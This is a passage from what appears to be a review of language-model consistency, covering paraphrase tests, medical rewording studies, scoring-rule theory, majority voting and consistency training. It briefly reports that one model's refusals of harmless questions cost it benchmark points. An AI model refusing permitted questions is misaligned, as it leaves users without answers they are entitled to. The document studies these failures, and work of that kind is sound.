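*Humanity's First Exam* both repeats and varies its questions, and shows how much inconsistency each method reveals. The five best models averaged only 86% when they had to get every try at a family of variants right. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. It got the same question right four times in a row 97.5% of the time, so repetition alone would have revealed almost no inconsistency. But it got all sixteen tries at a family of variants right only 92.4% of the time.

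Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions they failed on all six runs, and the rest from questions they failed on only some. For the top twelve models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of their four variants. A tester who tries only two of the four would miss that variant half the time.

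Models that score similarly on an ordinary test can also differ widely in consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families, although refusals of harmless questions account for 4.4 points of its shortfall. Family scores measure more than self-contradiction. The variants can have different correct answers, so the test needs an answer key, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer to one question fails the whole family.

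Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of families entirely right, but 63.1% at a lower effort setting, which gave it less time to reason. A clinic that plans to save money with a low-effort setting should therefore run its checks on that setting.

### Clinical models under rewording

Medical exam questions usually describe patients in a clinician's words. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial and work pressure, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve open models got 36.5% of the clinician versions wrong and 46.2% of the patient versions.

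The clinical version of one dementia case included "no hallucinations", while the patient's version included "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of the eleven models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version. When given the patient's version, eight of the eleven chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for causing visual hallucinations. All the models are small by current standards, so leading systems may do better, but the gap between the clinical and patient versions was not detectably smaller for the larger models in this group.

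The models in the triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues differed widely in stability. In the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, changes in tone and gender lowered accuracy by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 13.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. But a clinic that chose its system for stability alone would have picked MedGemma, which was the least accurate model on the original messages.

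Medical training doesn't reliably make a model more stable. Alkaeed and colleagues gave reworded versions of 200 medical questions to 16 open models, some general and some trained further on medicine. Some medical models were among the most stable, but others were less stable than their general counterparts. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers, so confidence is a poor substitute for asking the model again.

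*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) asked nine models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and then reworded the questions. Flip rates ranged from 3% to 37%. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B had a flip rate of 9.4%, about half that of the smaller MedGemma-4B. But with a blank gray image in place of the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Some of its consistency may come from answering without using the X-ray. A low flip rate is reassuring only if the answer also changes when it should, which testers can check by swapping in another patient's image.

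*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that emotional language improved the performance of some leading models and worsened that of others. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver disease caused by alcohol, but GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis when the patient adamantly denied drinking.

### False alarms

It is debatable whether that last case is a failed consistency check. A patient's denial is evidence, though weak compared with the blood tests, so a model may reasonably lower its confidence in the diagnosis somewhat. GPT-5 was wrong to drop the diagnosis, but we know that from the blood tests, not from the difference between the two answers. If the two cases really differ, P doesn't hold, and different answers may both be right.

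Such false alarms matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the flips. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, and in 50 of them the rewording changed the case enough to call for a different answer. If a model correctly changes its answer on those 50 and contradicts itself on 100 others, it will show 150 flips, a third of them false alarms. A better model that contradicts itself on only 10 others will show 60 flips, 50 of them false alarms.

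Even careful authors produce many faulty pairs. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of questions that people could solve and removed 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, a variant that changed the task, or a wrong answer key.

Alkaeed and colleagues point out that two texts can get a high similarity score without being equivalent, such as "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". So they required each version to imply the other, and checked this with a program trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, then a language model, and finally a clinical expert. Checking both directions is important because "severe chest pain" implies "chest pain", but not the reverse.

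Sadanandan and Behzadan used an even stricter rule, keeping a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. A language model applied the rule and rejected 93.3% of the rewordings built on negation. A second model, from another company, gave the same verdict on 458 of 500 pairs. Both models could still be wrong about the same pair, and some of the accepted rewordings are doubtful. For an ambiguous shadow, the right answer to "Is there any sign of a collapsed lung?" might be yes when the right answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is no. Changes of this kind produced flip rates of 25% to 35%, compared with 6% to 8% for synonyms, but some of those flips may not be real inconsistencies.

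Clinicians can vet pairs of descriptions by answering them. Gourabathina and colleagues did this and kept only the cases on which the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. As they acknowledge, an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that two descriptions are equivalent. A patient with mild pain and one with severe pain may both need a visit, even though the second needs it sooner.

An accurate reference program can sometimes show whether two versions of a question are close enough to compare. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to score chess positions and their mirror images. In 349 of 500 pairs, the original position included a right to castle that the mirrored position couldn't have, so the two were not strictly equivalent. They kept a pair only if the chess program Stockfish scored both positions within 0.8 of a pawn of each other. Medicine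 seldom has such a reliable reference, but testers can still measure how much the remaining differences matter. Singh and colleagues had three physicians check 300 retellings, and none of them found a missing or altered fact. However, language-model judges found that most of the patients' versions had gained some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. When Singh and colleagues looked only at the 106 questions with the patient's age stated and at most one such addition per retelling, the accuracy gap was 6.5 points instead of 9.6. Differences in content may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

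Discarding too many results can hide real failures. The models that Hu and colleagues tested often called a legal position illegal after the researchers rotated it. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 of the 500 rotated pairs received two ordinary scores, and an average over those pairs would leave out most of the failures. Testers should report refusals and unusable answers separately. They should also decide which pairs are valid before they see the model's answers, because it is tempting to find reasons to exclude failed pairs. If they later reread the failures for faulty pairs, they should also reread a random sample of the passes.

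## What an inconsistency says about accuracy

Every contradiction contains at least one wrong answer, so the flip rate sets a minimum for the model's error rate. The actual error rate can be much higher.

### The error floor

The model in the earlier example gave contradictory answers about 10 of 100 patients, each described in two equivalent ways. For each of those 10 patients, it answered "yes" once and "no" once, so exactly one of the two answers is wrong. That means at least 10 of its 200 answers are wrong.

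More generally, let d be the share of pairs on which the model contradicts itself, and s the share on which it gives the same wrong answer twice. Its average error rate on yes-or-no questions is

e = d/2 + s

Since s can't be negative, e is at least d/2. With more than two possible answers, both answers in a contradictory pair may be wrong, which can only raise the error rate. Equivalently, d is at most 2e, so a model that is right 95% of the time can contradict itself on at most 10% of pairs.

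A consistency check measures d but gives no information about s. The table shows three invented cases, each with 100 patients and two descriptions per patient.

| | Right on both | Right on one | Wrong on both | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 95% | 10% |
| Model B | 93 | 4 | 3 | 95% | 4% |
| Clinician | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0% |

The clinician never contradicts herself, but she makes four times as many errors as either model. A tester would have to find contradictions on more than 40% of pairs to prove from the flip rate alone that a model is less accurate than she is. A low flip rate proves even less about accuracy, because model B's 4% is compatible with any accuracy from 2% to 98%.

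Flips set a minimum error rate only if the two cases in each pair are equivalent. In the earlier example of 60 flips in 1,000 pairs, 50 of the flips were false alarms, so the other 10 show an error rate of at least 0.5%, rather than the 3% that all 60 would imply.

The calculation also treats both versions as equally common. Suppose that only one patient in ten writes in the style of the second version. Model A would then be wrong on 1% of real messages if all its errors occurred on that version, and on 9% if they all occurred on the usual one.

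Repeated runs similarly give a minimum number of errors. If a model recommends the emergency department in seven of ten runs and an appointment in the other three, and only one recommendation can be right, at least three of the ten answers are wrong.

### Probabilities that cannot all be right

A 60% chance of sepsis isn't proved wrong by the patient having sepsis or by the patient not having it, so probabilities need a different measure of accuracy. A common one is the squared error, or Brier score. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the square of the difference between the outcome and the stated probability, so lower scores are better.

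Take again the model that gives a 60% chance of sepsis and a 60% chance of no sepsis. If the patient has sepsis, the total squared error is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If the patient doesn't have sepsis, the two terms swap places and the total is still 0.52. A forecast of 50% for each would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. So we know before any test result comes back that 50% and 50% is the better pair.

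The mathematician Bruno de Finetti began the study of forecasts that lose in this way, using squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version with two parts:

- For every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever happens.
- For a coherent set, no other set does at least as well whatever happens.

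This is a dominance theorem, because one forecast beats another in every possible outcome. It applies to any continuous penalty that is "proper", meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying 60% and 0.2425 from saying 65%. If the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square, they expect 0.48 from saying 60% but 0.47 from saying 65%, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty. Removing the contradiction about sepsis would not lower this penalty either, since both pairs of forecasts score 1.0. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to penalties that are not simple sums over the separate forecasts.

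For squared error, the reason is geometric. The two forecasts about sepsis can be plotted as the point (0.6, 0.6). The coherent pairs all lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the truth is one of the two ends. The point on the line nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end is 0.52, the sum of the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.02, and the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that end, which is 0.50.

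The contradiction therefore accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.52. The rest comes from not knowing whether the patient has sepsis. Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure is the same kind of guaranteed gain, calculated with a logarithmic penalty.

The theorem also covers cases where one event includes another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 12% chance of returning to hospital within 7 days and a 9% chance of returning within 30. Changing both to 10.5% lowers the total squared error whether the patient returns in the first week, returns later in the 30 days, or does not return in that time.

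The guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error of each probability. If the patient has sepsis, moving both forecasts to 50% reduces the error on "no sepsis" from 0.36 to 0.25 but increases the error on "sepsis" from 0.16 to 0.25. A clinic that uses only the "sepsis" forecast would have been better off with the original for that patient.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a coherent rival. Suppose a doctor gives the same patient a 30% chance of having sepsis and a 70% chance of not having it. If the patient has sepsis, the doctor scores 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, almost twice the model's 0.52. If not, the doctor scores 0.18, much better than the model. Over many such patients, the incoherent model would have a lower average error than the doctor if more than 42.5% had sepsis.

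### Does incoherence cost anything?

Psychologists who study judgment have long disagreed about how much it matters that a person's beliefs agree with one another. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, calls this agreement coherence and distinguishes it from correspondence, which is agreement with the facts.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that coherence is a poor general test of good judgment. They compare two people's beliefs about HIV. One is 99% sure that the virus doesn't cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does, which is coherent. The other is 99.9% sure that it does and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't, which is incoherent because the probabilities add up to more than 100%. The coherent beliefs are disastrously wrong. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view,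 and its failure to introduce timely treatment led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

The traditional reply is that other people can exploit an incoherent person. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap, end up with the original item, and start again. Economists call such a person a money pump. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on the subject but no demonstration of anyone being continually exploited this way.

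They also looked for evidence that preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another, cost people money. Suppose someone prefers lottery A but values it at $3 and lottery B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her with neither ticket and $2 less. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people lost money like this. In one experiment, 33% of choices were reversals at first, but that share halved after three rounds of such trades and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, only 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds.

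These results are weaker evidence against coherence than the number of articles suggests. Most of the studies didn't measure whether incoherence harmed people, and Arkes and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. In the four experiments that did set up such trades, incoherence exposed people to losses until they learned to avoid them.

A fixed model may not learn from its losses. Suppose a company lets a program buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, at any price up to the program's own probability. If the program gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, a trader can sell it contracts on both outcomes for $1.20 in total, pay out exactly $1 and keep 20 cents. The program will accept the same trade tomorrow unless someone limits its purchases, makes it compare its prices or retrains it. Few clinics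 offer such trades, so the argument matters more for markets and insurance than for diagnosis.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that inconsistent behavior can be sensible. In their example, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket but would take it if there were two. He breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, which says that adding an option shouldn't make him prefer something he had rejected. But taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one, so both choices can be right. A consistency check that flagged him would raise a false alarm, though the example doesn't show that real contradictions are harmless.

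### Trading coherence for accuracy

The dominance theorem shows that the coherent replacement is always at least a little more accurate in total. But Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that anyone with limited time and attention often has to give up some accuracy to be coherent. One of his examples is a shopper choosing between three cars.

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
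|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A shopper who always buys the cheaper car is consistent, but would give up any amount of safety to save a dollar. A better rule is to buy the safer car when the prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise, but this rule can lead to circular choices. Suppose car A is safer than car B and costs $400 more, and B is safer than car C and costs $800 more. The shopper chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper.

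Another of Thorstad's shoppers compares two cereals carefully once, then buys the better one out of habit until the next review. In the meantime, its maker shrinks the box and raises the price. At the review the shopper switches, contradicting last week's choice although nothing has changed since last week. The shopper could avoid the contradiction by never reconsidering, but would then keep buying what is now the worse cereal. Similarly, when a developer corrects a model, its new answers contradict the old ones because the new ones are better.

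The shopper with the three cars could avoid circular preferences by weighing price and safety together. If each safety star is worth $1,000, the adjusted prices are $15,000 for A, $16,100 for B and $16,800 for C, so A ranks first, B second and C third. Thorstad accepts that considering all the information would remove the problem, but points out that people often can't. He claims only that the tradeoff between accuracy and consistency is common.

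His argument therefore depends on how hard it is to put in extra effort. A computer can often do more work easily, and the work may improve both accuracy and consistency. Longer searches made the chess engine Leela more consistent, for example, and they generally make chess engines stronger. The tradeoff is more likely to matter when an institution must choose between models that cost the same to run, since the most consistent one may be the least accurate, as MedGemma-27B was in the triage study.

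*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) argues that coherence is worth approaching even for those who can't reach it, and shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. For example, moving the two 60% forecasts only halfway toward the nearest coherent pair gives 55% and 55%, which lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever happens.

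However, forecasts can become less incoherent and also less accurate if they move in the wrong direction. Forecasts of 35% for sepsis and 70% for no sepsis are less incoherent than 60% and 60%, since they add up to 105% instead of 120%. But if the patient has sepsis, they score 0.91, much worse than the 0.52 for 60% and 60%. De Bona and Staffel therefore treat "more accurate is better" and "less incoherent is better" as compatible but not equivalent.

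The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Thorstad accepts these mathematical results, but argues that they apply to a finished set of beliefs, not to the process that produces them. An institution that already has two conflicting probabilities can improve their total score by moving them toward the nearest coherent pair. But if it is choosing between two models, the more coherent one is not guaranteed to be more accurate.

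### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves more also tend to be less accurate in practice. They built forecasters from eight language models of 2024 and compared the size of each one's contradictions with its Brier score on questions whose answers had since become known. Some questions came from forecasting websites, and a language model wrote others from news articles. In the table, 1 would mean that accuracy got steadily worse as contradictions grew, and 0 that there was no straight-line relationship. A negative number means that forecasters with larger contradictions tended to be more accurate.

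| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, of B given A, and of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Question and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Probability of A, of B, and of at least one | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. The simpler checks were unreliable, and all ten together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the models' scores on a general exam did. Some checks are weak guides because a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. For example, one that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself on reworded or negated questions. It does fail the conditional check, because its other answers imply a 25% chance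 that both events happen (half of 50%), and it gives 50%.

The study tested few forecasters, so even the high correlations could be different with other models. Paleka and colleagues also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. When they adjusted one model's forecasts to reduce contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

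Among people, consistency and accuracy may not be linked at all. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, interviewed 133 men, nearly all of them economists, about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. They told the men that among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5% test positive and 2.5% have the disease. They then asked them to estimate the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. By Bayes' rule, the first chance must be half the second. Published estimates are 34% and 68%, but answers of 10% and 20% would be just as consistent.

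Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the men's guesses with the published figures for the lifetime risks of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. Among the 125 men with both measures, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, practically zero. The two least accurate men were among the 24 who were perfectly consistent. Those 24 were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5 and the others by a factor of about 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

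The sample was large enough that the study would probably have detected a correlation of one third, so a strong link is unlikely in this group. But the study measured the men's consistency and accuracy with different questions. Someone who is good with conditional probabilities may never have read about prostate cancer, and someone who has read about it may be bad with conditional probabilities. The economists also had similar training, whereas the language models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a correlation easier to find among the models.

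An institution that knows the outcomes of past cases should compare models by their accuracy on those cases. When the outcomes are years away, checking whether forecasters' conditional probabilities are consistent gives some evidence about which forecaster is better. But a correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters doesn't show which of a forecaster's answers are wrong.

### When contradictions cost more than the average error

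The average error rate is a fair summary if nobody chooses the wording to get a particular answer and each decision stands alone. Otherwise, an inconsistent model can do more harm than you would expect from its average error rate.

Model A is right 95% of the time and contradicts itself on ten patients in a hundred. Suppose that four of the ten need a visit and six don't. If the wording of each patient's notes is a matter of chance, the model will on average miss two necessary visits and recommend three needless ones. If an insurer rewrites the notes so that the model advises against a visit whenever it can, the model will miss all four necessary visits and recommend no needless ones. Errors fall from five to four, but twice as many patients go without care they need. If patients instead learned to word the notes so that the model recommends a visit whenever it can, they would cause six needless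 visits.

Someone who knew the right answers and wanted the model to fail could make it wrong about all ten patients. It would still make fewer errors than the clinician in the table, who is wrong about 20. But a consistent clinician who is right 93% of the time would make only seven errors, so she would be the better choice in that case, even though she makes more errors than the model on average.

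The danger grows with the number of versions to choose from, since even the best models on *Humanity's First Exam* were much more likely to fail at least once in sixteen tries than on a single try. People who can resubmit a request have a similar advantage. If a model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a request each time, someone who submits it ten times has about a 40% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Resubmitting wouldn't help if the model always gave the same answer to the same request, even if it wrongly approved 5% of all requests. The institution can reduce the risk by limiting resubmissions or keeping the first answer.

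People can be manipulated in the same way. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 judges and other legal professionals read two realistic rape cases that rested on DNA evidence. 45% found the defendant guilty when the evidence was given as conditional probabilities, but only 32% did when the same evidence was given as counts, such as how many people in 100,000 would match without being the source. This is unfair to defendants, and it gives prosecutors a reason to choose the format that produces more convictions.

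Contradictions also do more harm when decisions have to fit together. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide, in separate queries, whether a patient should have an operation and whether the patient should stop taking a blood thinner beforehand. Stopping the drug raises the risk of a clot, which may be worth it to prevent bleeding during surgery. If the model's answers are to stop the drug but not operate, the patient takes on the risk without the benefit. If the right plan was to stop the drug and operate, this mixed plan contains one wrong answer, while continuing the drug and not operating contains two. Counting errors would rank the mixed plan higher, although it may be more dangerous.

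When a task involves many linked decisions, a person can do better than a model that is more accurate on each decision. If a treatment plan requires ten correct decisions, a model that is right 95% of the time on each, with independent errors, gets the whole plan right for only 60% of patients. A clinician who gets every decision wrong for 20% of her patients but makes no mistakes with the rest gets 80% of the plans right. With four decisions per plan, the two are about equal, at 81% and 80%. Real models' errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so 60% is probably too low. A hospital can measure the actual rate by scoring complete plans instead of separate answers.

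## Making the model more consistent

An institution can often make an inconsistent model more consistent, for example by describing each patient in several wordings and taking the majority answer. This makes the model more accurate only if its errors differ from one wording to the next, because a mistake it makes in every wording will also be the majority answer.

### Scatter and shared error

Suppose a patient has sepsis. A model receives the patient's notes in five wordings and gives the chance of sepsis as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If pᵢ is the forecast for wording i, p̄ the average forecast and y the truth (here 1), the average squared error splits into two parts:

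(1/n) Σ(pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

0.11 = 0.09 + 0.02

The first part, 0.09, is the squared bias, which is the squared error of the average forecast. The second, 0.02, is the variance, which measures how far the forecasts scatter around their average. If the clinic uses the average forecast of 70%, its squared error is 0.09, because averaging removes the variance but not the bias.

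*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures the share of AI models' error that comes from variance and calls it "error-incoherence". In the sepsis example, it would be 0.02/0.11, or 18%. Averaging up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to hard science questions reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. In the models tested, all from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that required longer reasoning, so averaging may help most on difficult cases. Averaging is less useful for a model that acts on its own, because the model usually can't undo an action and try again.

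### Formulas fitted to experts

Removing scatter can make human experts' judgments more accurate too. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinicians, who had used personality-test scores to decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Each formula copied the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores, but always gave the same answer for the same scores. On average, the clinicians' judgments correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the formulas' answers correlated 0.31.

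Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas with random weights did about as well as the fitted formulas, at 0.30, as long as each score counted in the right direction. The clinicians' skill in weighing the scores therefore contributed little to the fitted formulas' accuracy. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, so correcting the weights helped far more than removing the inconsistency.

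### A standard input format

The simplest fix is to give the model every case in the same form, with the same fields in the same order. Someone has to fill in the form, and the model doesn't get any details the form leaves out. If another language model fills it in from the patient's message, it can introduce new inconsistencies.

A fixed format also hides the variation in a model's answers without averaging it out. If a model is wrong 20% of the time across many wordings and the clinic picks one wording at random, its expected error rate is still 20%. Storing the model's first answer and repeating it whenever the case comes back doesn't lower the expected error rate either. In the asthma case described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro was perfectly consistent when it had to pick one of four letters, but it never picked emergency care. The institution should therefore compare several formats on past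 cases and keep the most accurate one.

### Voting over rewordings

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in five wordings, is wrong 20% of the time on each, and makes its errors independently. The majority is wrong if at least three answers are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Suppose a model answers five wordings of the same yes-or-no question and is wrong 20% of the time on each. Taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 5.8% if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 20% if all five wordings share the same errors.

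Real models fall between these extremes. In the last row of the table, the model is wrong on 5% of wordings for four out of five patients and on 80% of wordings for the rest. The flip rate after voting is how often two votes disagree when each uses a fresh set of five wordings.

| Errors | Error rate, one wording | Error rate, vote | Flip rate, one wording | Flip rate, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
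| Independent, equally likely for every patient | 20% | 5.8% | 32% | 10.9% |
| The same in every wording | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Concentrated on a fifth of patients | 20% | 18.9% | 14% | 2.4% |

In the last row, voting removes most of the inconsistency but hardly any of the errors. For the difficult patients, it raises the error rate from 80% to 94%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that if a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, the chance that voting gives the right answer falls to zero as the number of answers grows.

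*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the assumption of independence can be. In four sets of results, votes over 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to hard multiple-choice science questions were wrong 42% to 60% of the time. If every question had been equally hard and the wrong answers had spread evenly over the options, the votes would have been wrong less than 1% of the time in three of the sets and 8.8% of the time in the fourth.

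*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number is worth only 3.3. Using different models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

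Voting works better when wrong answers can be spread over many options, because the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) calculates an example in which a model gives the right answer on 30% of tries and no answer on 10%. A vote over 16 tries is right 7.4% of the time if all the wrong answers are the same, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 different answers. A choice between "emergency" and "appointment" has only one wrong answer, so the wrong votes can't be split.

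Voting over rewordings of a question often brings only modest gains. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested it with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and found that it raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average across six benchmarks, more than voting over repeated answers to the original wording. Adding typing errors to the questions made the answers differ more often but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording is also useful for models that grade other models' work. But *Model Capability Dominates* reports that telling a model to try different strategies did not help on competition mathematics. A plausible explanation is that rewording corrects mistakes caused by the wording, but not mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge or skill.

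Kozodoi and colleagues point out that gains of one or two points may not justify paying two to six times as much per question. An institution can reduce that cost by stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. With 16 votes, Li and Li made 28% to 30% fewer calls this way without changing any results.

A majority vote can also hide a warning. If two of five wordings lead the model to recommend emergency care and the other three lead it to recommend an appointment, the majority vote is for an appointment. When a missed emergency does far more harm than a needless visit, the clinic should set a lower threshold for recommending emergency care, such as two votes out of five, and test it on past cases.

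### Adjusting probabilities

When a model gives probabilities that contradict each other, the institution can replace them with the nearest coherent set. As explained earlier, this always lowers their total error under a suitable penalty. Paleka and colleagues built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that does this automatically. Given a question, it generates logically related questions, gets a probability for each question from an ordinary model, adjusts the probabilities until they are coherent, and returns the adjusted probability for the original.

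The program can still contradict itself. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording of it, and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. For the original question, the program combines the first two and answers about 55%. For the first rewording, it combines the last two and answers about 65%. Repeating the procedure on its own output reduces the gap, but the number of language model calls grows quickly. One round with all ten checks takes 49 calls per question, and four rounds would take nearly six million.

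Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only a few of the checks, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the average size of the contradictions and the Brier score on news questions, before adjustment and after four rounds of it. Lower is better for both. The "second event" check requires the chance of A to equal the average of its chances with and without some event B, weighted by how likely B is.

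| Measure | Before | Adjusted for negation | Adjusted for rewording | Adjusted for a second event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions on negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Contradictions on rewording | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Contradictions on conditional probabilities | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

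Adjusting for negation nearly eliminated contradictions on negation, but it doubled those on conditional probabilities and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two adjustments made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Overall, neither accuracy nor consistency on the other checks reliably improved.

The theorem still holds, because it concerns total error, while the Brier score here covers only the original questions. If the model forecasts negated questions badly, using those forecasts to correct the original forecasts can make them less accurate.

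Adjustment also removes evidence of inconsistency. If a model gives a 60% probability to both sepsis and no sepsis, its adjusted answers are the same as those of a model that gave 50% to each. The institution should keep the original answers, because disagreement between them can help it choose cases to review.

### Training for consistency

Training changes the model itself, so it adds nothing to the cost of each query. But the institution or its supplier must be able to retrain the model and must repeat the accuracy tests afterwards.

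In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to differently worded questions about a chest X-ray. When they trained it for agreement alone, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance.

The researchers then gave correct answers equal weight in the training. With only 500 pairs of questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. The number of correct answers fell from 133 to 130 out of 158, which could easily be chance, but a test this small can't rule out a real loss of several points. On X-rays from a Spanish collection they had not used in training, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

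Other methods don't need the correct answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's majority answer across several versions of a prompt as correct, and trains the model to give it every time. Questions without a majority are skipped. Across 11 datasets, agreement rose by 11.6% on average and F1, a score that counts both missed and false detections, rose by 8.9%. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studied a system that looks up documents before it answers, and also found that training for agreement alone preserved or improved accuracy. So the collapse to a single answer is avoidable. But wherever the majority answer is wrong, training on it teaches the model to repeat the mistake, and rewording the question will no longer reveal it.

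Training a model to be more accurate can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a small forecasting model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The training rewarded being right and stating suitable confidence, but not consistency. The model became more accurate, and its contradictions on the arbitrage measure fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the check that compares the chance of each of two events with the chance of both. But contradictions between questions and their negations grew by 46%. An institution that looked only at the overall figure would miss this increase, which would matter if staff sometimes ask whether a patient will recover and sometimes whether the patient won't.

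### When to repair first, and how to check accuracy

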